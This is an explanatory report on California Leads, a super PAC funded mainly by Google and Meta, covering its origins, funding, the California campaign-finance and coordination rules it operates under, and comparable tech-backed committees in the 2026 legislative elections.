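# California Leads, the super PAC funded by Google and Meta

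## What California Leads is and the politics it entered

California Leads is a political committee, commonly called a super PAC, that spends money on elections to the California State Legislature. Google and Meta supplied almost all of its starting money, $5 million each. It may raise and spend unlimited sums on independent expenditures, which are advertisements, mailings and other messages that urge voters to support or oppose a candidate and are not coordinated with any campaign. By contrast, an individual may give at most $5,900 per election directly to a legislative candidate (Johnson and Kimelman, *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, 2026). By the November 2026 election, California Leads had spent about $17 million backing moderate Democrats over more left-leaning ones, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races*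 (Wolffe, 2026).

### How the committee became public

The weekly AI newsletter Transformer reported on 30 January 2026, in *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, that Google and Meta had launched a super PAC for California with $10 million. Its spokesperson was Nathan Click, a former adviser to Governor Gavin Newsom. The committee was backing "pragmatic" candidates for the state legislature, a label that doesn't specify a party or a position on any bill.

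The news site Politico seems to have reported the committee's creation that same week, though the evidence for the date is indirect. Harikrishnan (2026), in *Meta Pours $65 Million Into Super PACs to Influence California’s Tech Policy*, wrote on Wednesday 4 February that Politico had covered the new Google and Meta committee "earlier this week". But Harikrishnan was reworking a slightly older Politico story about $65 million that Meta had put into two committees of its own. That story was out by Monday 2 February, the date of AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). If Harikrishnan took the phrase from the Politico story, "this week" means 26 to 30 January, which fits Transformer's item on the Friday.

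On 4 February, Politico published a longer article, *‘Woke up the sleeping giant’* (2026), which described California Leads as part of a wave of new Silicon Valley committees. It identified a third funder, the venture capital firm of Democratic donor Ron Conway, and reported that California Leads would work only on legislative races.

Google and Meta each gave California Leads $5 million in 2025, according to state filings reviewed by CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California's government, for *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). The committee reported more than $9.5 million in cash at the end of that year. The public heard about the committee in late January 2026, and these reports of its launch have encouraged people to date the contributions to that month by mistake.

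Google and Meta gave to California Leads before lawmakers introduced the bills of 2026 and before Matt Mahan, the tech industry's preferred candidate for governor, entered the race in the last week of January, so neither event can have prompted the gifts. Meta also moved $20 million to its California committee in July 2025 and, according to Harikrishnan, $45 million to a multistate committee in late September, but both sums made news only around the start of February. California committees file their reports on the second half of a year around the end of January, which probably explains some of the delay. Some of the tech money that seemed to arrive suddenly had therefore been given months earlier, but not all of it. The Google co-founder Sergey Brin put $20 million into a ballot measure committee in 2026.

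### One dominant party with two wings

The Legislature consists of an Assembly and a Senate. The Assembly's 80 members serve two-year terms, so all of its seats are on the ballot in every even-numbered year. The Senate's 40 members serve four-year terms, and half of its seats are on the ballot at a time. In 2026, voters were filling 100 of the 120 seats. A bill needs a majority of the full membership in each house, 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate, before it goes to the governor to sign or veto. Members may serve twelve years in all, and this limit regularly produces open seats, where no incumbent is running.

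Democrats hold a two-thirds supermajority in each house of the Legislature, which means at least 54 seats in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. This lets them raise taxes or override a veto without Republican votes. Control of the Legislature was therefore not seriously in doubt in 2026, and a donor hoping to change its direction had to consider which Democrats would hold seats.

The press sorts Democratic legislators into moderates, who are friendlier to business, and progressives, who are closer to labor unions and further to the left. These labels are unofficial and loose, since a legislator can side with unions on wages and with employers on housing. But they track a real division over how far the state should regulate companies, and that division gives companies a reason to spend money on Democratic candidates. Suppose Democrats hold 60 Assembly seats and all 20 Republicans oppose a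 bill to regulate AI. The bill needs 41 votes, so it fails if 20 Democrats vote against it or don't vote. In a safely Democratic district, a company has almost no chance of electing a Republican, but it may have a fair chance of electing a Democrat who will sometimes be one of those 20.

Business donors describe their spending as a counterweight to labor. "In California, the unions control Sacramento," the crypto executive Chris Larsen told Politico. Larsen and the investor Tim Draper are the main funders of Grow California, a separate committee that worked in many of the same races as California Leads. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, promised two dozen AI bills for 2026, and her group warned Newsom and other possible presidential candidates that union support would depend on their willingness to protect jobs from AI. CalMatters counted more than 50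 bills to regulate AI in the legislative session that began in December 2024. With Congress deadlocked and President Trump hostile to AI regulation, Sacramento was one of the few places where such rules could realistically pass.

Oil and real estate interests had long used well-funded committees to shape the Legislature, but large technology companies were late to do so. Silicon Valley's donors mostly gave to federal races or an occasional ballot measure, and its companies hired lobbyists to fight bills already introduced. Uber was an exception. In 2020 it and similar companies spent more than $200 million on a ballot measure about the status of their drivers. *‘Woke up the sleeping giant’* attributes some of the industry's later reluctance to the cost and ugliness of that fight. Uber has since spent millions electing sympathetic Democrats to the Legislature, so Google and Meta were adopting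 a method it had already tried.

A dollar also has more effect in a legislative race than in a statewide one. The Phoenix Project, a group that monitors political money in the Bay Area and criticizes the tech industry's role in it, argues in *The Astroturf Network Goes Statewide* that $1 million goes unnoticed in a campaign for governor but "makes waves" at the local level. Its example is Los Angeles, but an Assembly district, with roughly half a million residents, is much closer in size to a city than to a state of some 39 million. The group also ranks California Leads and Grow California as the most successful of the tech-backed organizations, a judgment that carries some weight because the group opposes them.

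### How the top-two primary works

Since 2012, California has used a top-two primary for the Legislature instead of separate Democratic and Republican primaries. All candidates share one ballot in June, every voter may choose any of them, and the two with the most votes advance to November, whatever their party. Even a candidate who wins more than half the vote in June has to run again in November. Voters cannot write in the name of a candidate who finished third in the primary on the November ballot.

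The table illustrates the effect with invented results for a district where 100,000 people vote in June and 70,000 of them choose a Democrat. The Democratic votes are the same in both columns, and only the number of Republican candidates, one or two, changes.

| Candidate | One Republican runs | Two Republicans run |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate Democrat | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Progressive Democrat | 25,000 | 25,000 |
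| Third Democrat | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| First Republican | 30,000 | 16,000 |
| Second Republican | none | 14,000 |
| Who advances | Republican and moderate Democrat | Moderate and progressive Democrats |

With a single Republican in the race, the Republican finishes first in June but will almost certainly lose in November, when most of the 70,000 Democratic voters unite behind the remaining Democrat. In practice, the moderate has won the seat in June, by 2,000 votes over a progressive who might have beaten the Republican just as easily. If 1,001 people had switched from the moderate to the progressive, the progressive would have advanced and very probably won the seat. A group that can move a little over 1% of the June vote can therefore decide who represents the district, and fewer people usually vote in June than in November.

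Because two Republicans split their party's vote, the two leading Democrats advance to the general election. That leaves 30,000 Republican voters without a candidate from their party. Those who still vote in the race must choose a Democrat, and many will presumably prefer the moderate. An outside group can then spend again, this time to reach a larger electorate.

Assembly District 67, which covers parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties, looked likely to produce the first situation. In April 2026 Ada Briceño, a labor leader and former hotel worker, was confident of taking one of the two places. She had endorsements from the California Democratic Party, the Working Families Party and Senator Bernie Sanders, and her own polling put her well ahead of the nearest other Democrat, Mark Pulido, a city councilmember in Cerritos. Wolffe reports that interest groups then spent $9.2 million attacking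 her and promoting him before the 2 June primary. Pulido advanced, and in November he won the seat. Briceño firmly blames the money, but as the losing candidate she has reason to, and a private poll taken before the advertising began cannot show how the race would have gone without it. Under the rules, a candidate in her position had to beat a fellow Democrat in June to have any chance in November.

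The race also shows that the labels "progressive" and "moderate" don't map neatly onto party and business support. Briceño, the progressive, had the state party's endorsement, which made the moderate the outsider to the party organization. Briceño was also backed by some business money, $500,000 from two regional cardrooms.

### A governor on the way out

Newsom could not run again in 2026, because California limits its governors to two terms. This was a problem for the technology industry because he had vetoed several bills that large companies opposed, and lobbyists who failed to stop a bill in the Legislature could still hope he would veto it. His successor might be less accommodating. The race to replace him was wide open, more so after Attorney General Rob Bonta decided not to run, as KQED's *Buckle Up* reported.

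Robert Singleton is in charge of California policy at Chamber of Progress, an industry association that technology companies fund. He told Politico that companies had overcome their hesitation because of the "mountain of legislation" coming through Sacramento, Newsom's departure and the lack of action in Congress. He was describing the industry in general, so his explanation does not establish why Google or Meta funded California Leads. It is consistent with the committee's decision to focus only on the Assembly and Senate, since companies that can no longer count on a veto have more reason to care who sits in the two houses that decide whether a bill reaches the governor. Meta left open the possibility that its own committees would also spend on the governor's race.

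Some legislators saw the new money as a threat from the start. Josh Lowenthal, a Democratic Assembly member who had written bills to regulate social media, said at an event in early 2026 that the money scared him. He predicted that within three years it would be entrenched enough to change the Legislature's makeup for a generation.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2025 | California Leads is filing reports with the state. Google and Meta have given $5 million each, and the committee holds more than $9.5 million in cash. |
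| 26–30 January 2026 | Politico reports the committee's creation, most likely in this week. Transformer carries the news on 30 January. |
| 4 February 2026 | Politico describes California Leads as one of several new Silicon Valley committees with plans for legislative races. |
| March 2026 | CalMatters publishes its analysis of the 2025 filings, which dates the companies' gifts to that year. |
| 2 June 2026 | California holds its top-two primary. |
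| 29 October 2026 | Spending on Assembly and Senate races for the year stands at more than $128 million, by the count of Johnson and Kimelman, against $74.2 million in 2022 and nearly $100 million in 2024. |
| 3 November 2026 | Californians elect a new Legislature and a successor to Newsom. At least nine Democrats with tech industry backing win seats. |
| 9 November 2026 | Wolffe puts the spending of California Leads at $17 million and that of Grow California at $24 million, together 30% of all independent expenditures on the year's legislative races. |

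## How the law lets companies spend without limit on California elections

A company may give money directly to a candidate for the California Legislature, which federal law forbids in races for Congress. But companies face the same limit as individuals, $5,900 per election, according to *State Contribution Limits and Voluntary Expenditure Ceilings* from the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state agency that interprets and enforces California's campaign finance law. The June and November elections count separately, so a donor can give one candidate $11,800 over the year.

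A company giving at most $5,900 at a time would need 848 contributions to reach $5 million. If Google had chosen one candidate in each of the 100 legislative races of 2026 and given each the maximum for both the primary and the general election, it would have spent $1.18 million, less than a quarter of what it gave California Leads. Giving through subsidiaries would not have raised the limit, because the Commission adds together contributions from affiliated entities.

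The rest of the money can take another route:

1. The company gives to a committee that does not itself contribute to state candidates. No limit applies to this gift.
2. The committee chooses races, hires consultants and buys mailers, television spots and online advertising for or against candidates. No limit applies to this spending either.
3. The candidates who benefit receive no money, and neither they nor their staff may help to plan the advertising.

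A committee that contributes to state candidates may take no more than $9,800 a year from any one donor for that purpose. It may take any amount if it does not give the money to candidates' campaigns.

Google or Meta could also have bought advertisements in its own name instead of funding the committee. According to *Campaign Manual 6* (2024), the Fair Political Practices Commission's guide for such donors, a company that spends $1,000 or more of its own money on independent expenditures in a year becomes a committee itself and must file reports. Pooling the money spares each company from running its own campaign operation.

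California sets voluntary spending ceilings for candidates. An Assembly candidate who accepted the 2026 ceiling could spend up to $784,000 on the primary. Interest groups spent nearly twelve times that amount on the primary in Assembly District 67. The ceiling does not limit spending by outside groups, even if the candidate has accepted it.

### Why the limit does not cover independent spending

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court upheld limits on contributions to candidates and struck down limits on independent spending. It treated political spending as a form of speech protected by the First Amendment, but accepted preventing corruption as a sufficient reason to limit contributions. A large contribution can be made in exchange for a favor. The justices reasoned that money spent without consulting the candidate is less useful to the candidate and harder to trade for a favor.

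*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) extended this protection to corporations. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 presidential primaries, but federal law barred corporations from paying for that kind of communication with their own funds. Five of the nine justices held that the government may not suppress independent political speech just because the speaker is a corporation, and that independent expenditures do not cause corruption or the appearance of it. Eight justices upheld the disclosure rules, so states may still require committees to name their donors.

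*Citizens United* dealt with what a corporation spends itself, and left open what it may give to someone else's committee. A federal appeals court in Washington answered that question two months later in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. The judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a gift to a group that does nothing else. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reached the same result in April 2010, when it ruled for the Long Beach chamber of commerce against a city limit on gifts to committees that spent independently. In 2012 the Supreme Court reversed a Montana court decision upholding that state's ban on corporate spending, which removed any doubt that *Citizens United* applied to state elections.

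Companies could spend independently on California state races even before the federal rulings of 2010. The state's present contribution limits date from Proposition 34, which voters approved in 2000 as an amendment to the Political Reform Act, California's main campaign finance law. Proposition 34 exempted gifts to committees as long as the committees did not use the money for contributions to state candidates. That exemption is now in section 85303 of the Government Code, and the federal rulings prevent the Legislature from removing it. If California capped gifts to independent committees at $5,900, a court would almost certainly strike down the cap.

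Supporters of tighter rules dispute that this spending is independent. Paul S. Ryan, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, which favors stricter regulation of political money, complained of "blatant coordination between so-called 'independent' groups and the candidates they support" in the group's *California Fair Political Practices Commission Urged to Adopt Proposed “Coordination” Regulations*. Even without coordination, a candidate can see who paid for the advertising and be grateful. The majority in *Citizens United* anticipated this and held that gratitude and better access do not amount to corruption. So under current law, proof that legislators feel indebted to Google and Meta would not by itself justify a limit. The underlying dispute is about what should count as corruption.

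### The state's name for a super PAC

The term "super PAC" comes from federal politics. After *SpeechNow*, the Federal Election Commission let groups register as committees that make only independent expenditures, and these became known as super PACs. California has no separate legal category for them. Under state law, a group that receives $2,000 or more in a year for political purposes is a "recipient committee". It is a "general purpose committee" if it backs a range of candidates or measures, and a "primarily formed committee" if it exists mainly to support or oppose one candidate or measure.

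California Leads, which backed candidates in many districts, fits the description of a state general purpose committee. The political funds of many unions and trade associations also fit it, including funds that give directly to candidates. The classification affects what California Leads must disclose and whom it may talk to.

### What counts as coordination

If a committee coordinates an advertisement with the candidate it helps, the cost counts as a contribution to that candidate and the $5,900 limit applies. A coordinated $200,000 mailing would be nearly 34 times the limit.

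The Fair Political Practices Commission's regulation *Made at the Behest; Independent versus Coordinated Expenditures* sets the test for whether spending is independent. Spending is not independent if the committee acts at the candidate's request or suggestion, or arranges the communication with the candidate beforehand. It is also not independent if the candidate takes part in any decision about the communication's content, timing, location, audience or volume, or even discusses one of these with the people producing or paying for it. The same rules apply to the candidate's agents.

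Private conversations are hard to prove, so the Commission also lists circumstances in which it presumes coordination. The committee can rebut the presumption but must supply the evidence. The Commission lengthened the list in October 2015 (Inside Political Law, *California Approves Strict Rules on Super PAC Coordination*, 2015).

The Commission presumes coordination if a committee hires someone who also provides the candidate with professional services related to campaign or fundraising strategy in the same campaign. On that wording, the presumption would cover a pollster who advises both the committee and the candidate on strategy, but not a printer who only prints for them. It also applies if the committee's founder or leader held a senior position on the candidate's staff during the current campaign, which is counted from twelve months before the primary.

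An ad also doesn't qualify as independent if the committee reproduces all or much of a candidate's video or leaflet. This applies even if the candidate posted the video for anyone to download, according to the law firm Wiley's newsletter *California Cracks Down on Coordination Through New Rules*. In federal races, campaigns have posted silent footage of their candidates online for super PACs to use, which California's rule prevents. The Commission also presumes coordination when a committee bases its spending on information about messaging, polling or spending plans that came from the candidate, even indirectly.

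In a hypothetical case, a committee invites an Assembly candidate to an interview about data centers and likes her answers. It gets her portrait, biography and position paper from her staff. It writes its own leaflet, decides on its own where to send it, and mails it to 50,000 households. One of the companies funding the committee has already given her campaign $5,900. None of these facts alone makes the mailing coordinated, provided nobody discussed the leaflet with her before it went out. The committee can legally tell her about it afterwards.

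The Commission enforced these rules against Vote Matters, a committee that supported Joe Coto for the State Senate and hired two people who had run his campaign's field operation to do similar work for its independent program. The Commission treated more than $110,000 of the committee's spending as an illegal contribution to Coto, according to Inside Political Law's *California Penalizes Campaign Committee for Coordination Violation* (2015). In August 2015, almost three years after Coto lost the election, he, his campaign committee and Vote Matters agreed to pay a total of $16,000, less than 15% of the illegal contribution. Penalties this small and late are a weak deterrent for a committee that can spend millions on a few races, although a finding of coordination would also embarrass the candidate.

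Two exceptions in the regulation matter more to a committee like California Leads than the presumptions do. First, exchanging information with another general purpose committee does not by itself make a committee's later spending coordinated. If California Leads and Grow California both have that status, they could lawfully have shared polling and divided districts between them, though working in many of the same races doesn't prove that they did. Second, spending is not coordinated merely because a candidate asked the committee to spend money for a different candidate. A sitting legislator may therefore ask a committee to help an ally in another district.

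Some campaign lawyers think California's rules are too strict. In its newsletter, Wiley objected in particular to the presumption against committees that a candidate's relatives fund or run. It argued that the presumption may be open to constitutional challenge because *Citizens United* held that independent speech carries little risk of corruption, but the Commission has kept the presumption.

### What committees must disclose, and when

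Unlimited money comes with fairly detailed reporting. Committees file with the Secretary of State, who publishes the reports online, and the Commission can fine those who break the rules. The main reports for a state general purpose committee are these:

| Report | When the committee files it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of organization (Form 410) | Within ten days of receiving $2,000 | The committee's name, treasurer and officers |
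| Campaign statement (Form 460) | Twice a year, and before elections in which the committee is spending | Donors of $100 or more, payments and cash in hand |
| Independent expenditure report (Form 496) | Within 24 hours, during the 90 days up to an election | The candidate, the amount, the date and a short description of the spending |
| Verification (Form 462) | Within ten days of the spending | An officer's signed declaration that the spending was independent |

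The 24-hour reports are the quickest way to see spending on a race. Committees file them during the 90 days before an election. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Campaign Filing Schedule* (2025) for political parties lists the 2026 periods as 4 March to 2 June and 5 August to 3 November, and the same 90-day rule applies to other committees. A committee must report once its spending on one candidate adds up to $1,000. In an example from the Commission's *24-hour Independent Expenditure Report*, a committee spends $500 on a candidate 60 days before the election and another $600 with 20 days left, so it must report within 24 hours of the second payment. If an advertisement features two candidates equally, the committee divides the cost between them and files a report for each.

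Outside those periods, a general purpose committee can usually wait for its half-yearly statement unless its spending triggers an earlier report. The state deadline for the late 2025 statement was 2 February 2026, because 31 January fell on a Saturday. The San Francisco Ethics Commission's *Filing Schedule for San Francisco General Purpose Recipient Committees* (2025) gives the same date for local committees. Anyone who gives $10,000 or more in a year must also file as a "major donor", but normally on the same half-yearly schedule.

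Filing deadlines are closer together before an election. The San Francisco schedule lists full statements due on 23 April and 21 May 2026, ahead of the June primary, matching the state's deadlines of 40 and 12 days before an election. Voters could then look up a committee's donors before the polls closed.

California also requires disclosure in the advertisements themselves, since most voters never read the filings. The DISCLOSE Act, a 2017 law, requires a committee's advertisement to name the committee and its three largest donors of $50,000 or more. An advertisement that is an independent expenditure on a candidate must also state that no candidate authorized it. A 30-second television ad must show the names for at least five seconds. A mailer from California Leads in the spring of 2026 should therefore have named both Google and Meta, since each had given far more than $50,000.

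However, the label covers only the largest donors from the twelve months before the committee paid for the advertisement. Suppose a company gave $5 million in August 2025 and nothing more. An advertisement bought in May 2026 would have to name the company if it was among the top three donors. One bought in October 2026, in the final weeks before the election, would not have to name it, even if the committee was still spending the same money. The contribution would still appear in the filings.

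Primarily formed committees are those that exist for a particular candidate or measure. *Reporting Independent Expenditures*, from the Fair Political Practices Commission, says they must also report their ten largest donors if they raise $1 million or more and at least one donor has given $10,000. The Commission publishes the lists on its website. Because the requirement appears among the duties of primarily formed committees, a general purpose committee can spend far more across many districts without having to produce such a list. Its donors are still public, but readers have to compile the ranking from its regular statements.

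The filings leave out important information. Once two companies' money is in the same account, nobody can tell which company paid for which advertisement. The reports give an amount and a label such as "mailer", but not the text, the reason the committee chose that district, or what a donor told the committee when it gave. California Leads has maintained that its donors do not choose its candidates, and the filings can neither confirm nor refute that. It would be legal if they did, since the coordination rule restricts dealings between the committee and the candidate, and donors are free to direct the committee. Most importantly, unless the Commission investigates, the public has only the officer's signed declaration to show whether a candidate knew that help was coming.

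### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Lawmakers and the Fair Political Practices Commission changed many details of the system in 2025, but companies can still spend without limit. The Commission's *Recent Changes to the Political Reform Act* (2026) lists a wider ban on foreign money in ballot measure campaigns, stricter checks on card payments, and the inflation adjustment that produced the $5,900 limit. Another new law prepares for the replacement of Cal-Access, the Secretary of State's aging disclosure website. When the new system goes live, committees will no longer have to verify their 24-hour independent expenditure reports. This will reduce paperwork, but it may also remove a requirement that an officer personally vouch for what the committee reports.

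A larger change went to the voters on 3 November 2026. Proposition 4 would have repealed a ban on using public money for election campaigns that voters approved in 1988. Ballotpedia's *California voters will decide on a proposition to allow public financing* explains that the Legislature could not lift the ban alone, and that courts had overturned an attempt to do so in 2016. Charter cities have wider powers of self-government, and some, including Los Angeles, San Francisco and Oakland, already fund candidates. Lawmakers placed the repeal on the ballot by votes of 29 to 8 in the Senate and 59 to 20 in the Assembly.

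The measure would have let the state and local governments set up public funding programs for candidates who accepted spending limits and showed broad support in their districts, but it would not have created a program or spent any money on campaigns itself. Supporters, including the League of Women Voters of California, argued in the California Secretary of State's *Repeals Prohibition Against Public Funding of Election Campaigns* that public money would let people without rich backers compete. Opponents, including former Commission chair Dan Schnur, called it a blank check and pointed out that candidates could take public money and still raise private money. In the weeks before the vote, *Will California's Prop. 4 curb the influence of money in politics?* (Yu, 2026) reported another objection, that there was little evidence that public funding draws more candidates into races.

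Voters rejected Proposition 4, so the ban stays in place for most state and local candidates. The defeat became official on 19 November, according to LAist's *Prop 4 fails, ending latest effort to allow taxpayer funding* (2026).

Proposition 4 would not have limited what California Leads could raise or spend, even if it had passed. A public funding program might have given a candidate like Ada Briceño more money to answer the advertising against her, but she would have had to accept a spending limit that would not have applied to the groups attacking her. California could not have offset their spending by giving her an extra public dollar for each dollar they spent. The Supreme Court struck down a similar system in Arizona in 2011 because it burdened the speech of the candidates and groups whose spending triggered the payments.

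## Who paid for California Leads, who runs it and how it differs from similar committees

California Leads began with $5 million each from Google and Meta and $100,000 from SV Angel, Ron Conway's venture capital firm, all given in 2025. According to CalMatters, nobody else contributed that year. Conway's firm supplied only about 1% of the money, but he is a prominent Democratic donor and an ally of Newsom, and his name may have helped a committee that planned to spend in contests between Democrats.

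These sums were small for both companies. Meta had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, or about $5 million every 13 minutes. Alphabet, Google's parent company, takes in $5 million in less than seven minutes.

Meta may have started giving to California Leads as early as June 2025. SomaliScan's *Meta Platforms Inc*, a page that compiles government records of political contributions, lists $50,000 from Meta on 30 June. The page omits the rest of Meta's $5 million, so it is incomplete, and I would check the entry against the state's own records. If the entry is correct, California Leads existed seven months before the public heard of it. The Phoenix Project is wrong to date the committee's creation to early 2026, because California Leads already had more than $9.5 million at the end of 2025.

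That balance means the committee had spent at most about $600,000 of its $10.1 million by then, probably on polling, research and staff, since the first votes were still five months away.

### Where the other $7 million came from

Wolffe reports that California Leads spent $17 million, about $6.9 million more than its three original gifts combined. Unless the committee ran up large unpaid bills, it received more money during 2026.

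The best official clue to who funded California Leads is the Fair Political Practices Commission's list of top donors to committees formed for a single candidate or ballot measure. California Leads is on the list because it gave $100,000 to a committee supporting David Penaloza, an Assembly candidate from Santa Ana. The 18 November version lists Meta and Google as the top donors to California Leads (FPPC, 2026).

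The list doesn't show how much Google and Meta gave, so there are two possible explanations for the additional $6.9 million. Each company may have given again, or both may have stopped at $5 million while smaller donors gave the rest. The second explanation requires at least two new donors, because a single donor of $6.9 million would have displaced one of the companies from the top two. Wolffe's remark that Meta and Google "mostly" funded the committee is consistent with both explanations, since $10 million is already 59% of $17 million. Further gifts from the two companies are the simpler explanation, but the list doesn't prove them.

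The extra money probably arrived after the June primary. On 5 June, TIME (2026) put the companies' contributions at $5 million each. On 16 June, Davisite's *The Sleeping Giant Is in Your District Too* (2026), a post on a local blog, gave the same $10 million total and estimated that California Leads and Grow California had together spent more than $14 million. By November the two committees had spent $41 million, roughly two-thirds of it after mid-June. California Leads could have paid for its whole primary campaign out of the first $10 million. This dating is tentative because both June accounts may have repeated an old figure for the contributions.

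The $100,000 for Penaloza also shows how donors can become harder to identify. The committee that received it, Focused on Affordability, got larger sums from the California Chamber of Commerce's election committee and from a coalition that includes insurers and charter schools. Its leaflets should have named California Leads as one of the three largest donors. A voter would then have had to look up California Leads to learn that Google and Meta funded it.

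### Who runs the committee

Political operatives run California Leads. *‘Woke up the sleeping giant’* names one of them, Nathan Click, a longtime Newsom adviser who is also the committee's spokesman. The treasurer and officers listed in its statement of organization may not be the people who choose the districts. In many committees, the treasurer is a compliance specialist who keeps the books and files the reports, while outside consultants plan the campaign. The regular campaign statements list those consultants' firms as payees.

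The committee's stated purpose is to back "pragmatic" candidates, with no mention of technology. Meta was more direct about the committee it runs alone, telling CalMatters that the money would help candidates who "support and defend the American tech industry." Since Meta paid for both committees, the difference in wording probably reflects their intended audiences more than what Meta wanted from them.

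### The claim that donors do not choose the candidates

In February 2026 California Leads said that Google and Meta would not be involved in picking candidates or shaping strategy. Politico attributed the statement to the committee, not to a named person. The committee made it before doing most of its spending, so it doesn't show whether the companies stayed out of later decisions.

Even if the claim is true, it could matter less than it seems to, because donors can choose operatives whose judgment they already know and decide whether to give again. A committee that starts with $10 million and spends $17 million has to raise more. If Google and Meta gave again after the June primary, they did so knowing which candidates their first gifts had helped. They would not have needed to issue instructions, because the operatives would have known that the next contribution depended on satisfying the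 donors.

The most convincing evidence for the claim would be a decision against the donors' interests, such as heavy spending for a candidate who had promised to vote for an AI bill that both companies were fighting. A written agreement keeping company staff out of meetings about candidates would also help, particularly if the operatives confirmed under oath that everyone had followed it.

Emails in which a company lobbyist proposed districts would undercut the claim, as would a candidate questionnaire drafted by Google or Meta. The campaign statements could provide weaker evidence if they showed that California Leads and Meta's own committee paid the same strategist. Meta could easily pass on its wishes through that person, but a shared strategist would not prove that it had done so.

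The choices California Leads made fit both the companies' interests and the committee's own account of them. Its favored candidates, Mark Pulido and Penaloza, ran against two labor organizers, Ada Briceño and Jessie Lopez. The Phoenix Project notes that both organizers called for regulating AI. Google and Meta would presumably have approved of the committee's choices, but an operative who had never spoken to either company and was just looking for business-friendly Democrats would likely have picked the same side. CalMatters' 2026 voter guide also lists California Leads and Uber's committee as supporters of the same State Senate candidate, Esmeralda Soria. Many of these choices may reflect a view that California business groups share rather than anything specific to Google or Meta.

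### Grow California

Grow California, the committee of Chris Larsen and Tim Draper, spent $24 million, compared with $17 million for California Leads. Larsen, who co-founded the crypto company Ripple Labs, had put in $5 million by early February. Around then, *Dems terrified as wealthy new players* (2026) reported that the group had about $40 million in commitments. The Phoenix Project cautions that nobody had verified that figure, and adds that Larsen intended to give $30 million himself and to stay involved for several election cycles. The $24 million Grow California had spent by November is 60% of the amount reportedly promised.

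Shaudi Fulp, a lobbyist, runs Grow California. Fulp also helped launch Garry's List, a nonprofit that the tech investor Garry Tan runs to promote his politics in San Francisco and across the state.

Larsen and Draper are blunter about their purpose than California Leads is. They describe their committee as a "counterforce" to organized labor, and Larsen complained that the Legislature is "too beholden" to established interests. He says he started the committee before a health care union proposed a one-time 5% tax on the very rich, though the proposal made him and other donors more willing to spend.

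According to the Phoenix Project, California Leads mostly paid for messages supporting its candidates, while Grow California spent heavily on attacks on their opponents. This would have suited Google and Meta, whose names had to appear on California Leads' advertising, but there is no evidence that the committees agreed to divide the work this way. Both committees spent the money on their own advertising rather than giving it to candidates, although the Phoenix Project describes California Leads' money as going into "candidate coffers" and TIME writes of candidates receiving "donations" from both groups.

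### Meta's own committees

Meta gave far more to its own committees than to California Leads. It gave $20 million to Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, known as Meta California, and $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project, which works in several states. Its original $5 million for California Leads was about 7% of the combined $70 million.

Meta gave more than $25 million to 44 California committees in 2025, according to CalMatters. Nearly all of it went to Meta California and California Leads. Meta also gave $150,000 to the California Democratic Party and up to $5,900 each to 20 sitting legislators from both parties.

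Reuters reported at Meta California's launch that the committee would support candidates of either party for state offices who favored AI innovation over stringent rules, and that Meta planned to spend tens of millions of dollars through it. Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, warned in Engadget's *Meta is launching a California super PAC* that Sacramento's rules could "stifle innovation" and "block AI progress". Rice and another Meta policy executive, Greg Maurer, were likely to lead the committee. If they did, the people choosing its candidates were also responsible for Meta's position on legislation, an arrangement California Leads says it avoids.

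Meta has also funded California campaigns outside legislative races. The FPPC lists $602,000 from Meta California for Proposition 1, a bond measure for veterans' and affordable housing, to which OpenAI and Anthropic gave $500,000 each. In late May, Meta gave $245,000 to a committee supporting the Democrat Xavier Becerra for governor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech billionaires line up behind Xavier Becerra in California governor race*.

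Some of Meta's money passes through other organizations before it reaches a race. The FPPC lists Meta and a large physicians' group as the top donors to the California Medical Association's independent expenditure committee. That committee gave $75,000 to the same pro-Penaloza committee that California Leads funded. It also gave $100,000 to a committee supporting another Assembly candidate, Sara Deen, which received $300,000 from the California Teachers Association, a major union. Nobody can trace Meta's dollars within the medical association committee's account, and the doctors presumably had their own reasons for both gifts. But a total that covers only Meta California and California Leads will understate how much Meta has put into California elections.

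The American Technology Excellence Project is harder to track because it works across state lines. ProPublica keeps a database of "527 groups", political organizations named after a section of the federal tax code, many of which report to the IRS instead of the Federal Election Commission. The database lists Meta as the largest California-based donor to these groups, with $46 million over two years. It also lists the Project as a donor of $6 million, so the Project has passed some of its money to other groups.

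### Zuckerberg's control, and Brin's separate fortune

Rick Hasen, an election law scholar at UCLA, argues in The Verge's *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals* that a gift from Meta may reflect one man's preferences in a way that a gift from Google does not. He describes Meta's committee as a way for Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to spend company money on his own political choices. Zuckerberg's shares carry extra votes, which give him a majority of shareholder votes even though he owns a much smaller part of the company. Hasen finds it notable that Zuckerberg uses the company's money even though he is rich enough to pay for this himself.

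Hasen says no single majority shareholder can dictate what Google does. That is accurate, but Google differs less from Meta than this suggests, because its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. Although Hasen was discussing Meta's own committee, his reasoning applies equally to the $5 million Meta gave California Leads, since Zuckerberg controls Meta. That control gave him the power to direct these gifts, but it does not show that he took a personal interest in an Assembly race.

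Brin spent his own money, separately from Google. *Silicon Valley Donors Poured $194M Into California Politics* (Hase, 2026) put his contributions for the year at $85 million by late July, 17 times Google's original gift to California Leads. Brin also gave Matt Mahan's campaign for governor the legal maximum of $78,400, according to Bloomberg Government's *Brin Backs Silicon Valley Mayor for California Governor* (2026).

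Brin also had a motive that Google lacked. The wealth tax, which reached the November ballot as Proposition 40, applied to individuals and trusts, so Google would not have owed anything. Building a Better California, a committee whose top donors include Brin and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, put $158.5 million into the campaign against the tax. Counting that as Google's money would make the company look like a far bigger spender in California politics than it was.

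Another committee, Golden State Promise, raised $10 million to oppose the tax. The FPPC lists $5 million from Larsen and $5 million from Ripple Labs, though the Phoenix Project credits Larsen with the full amount.

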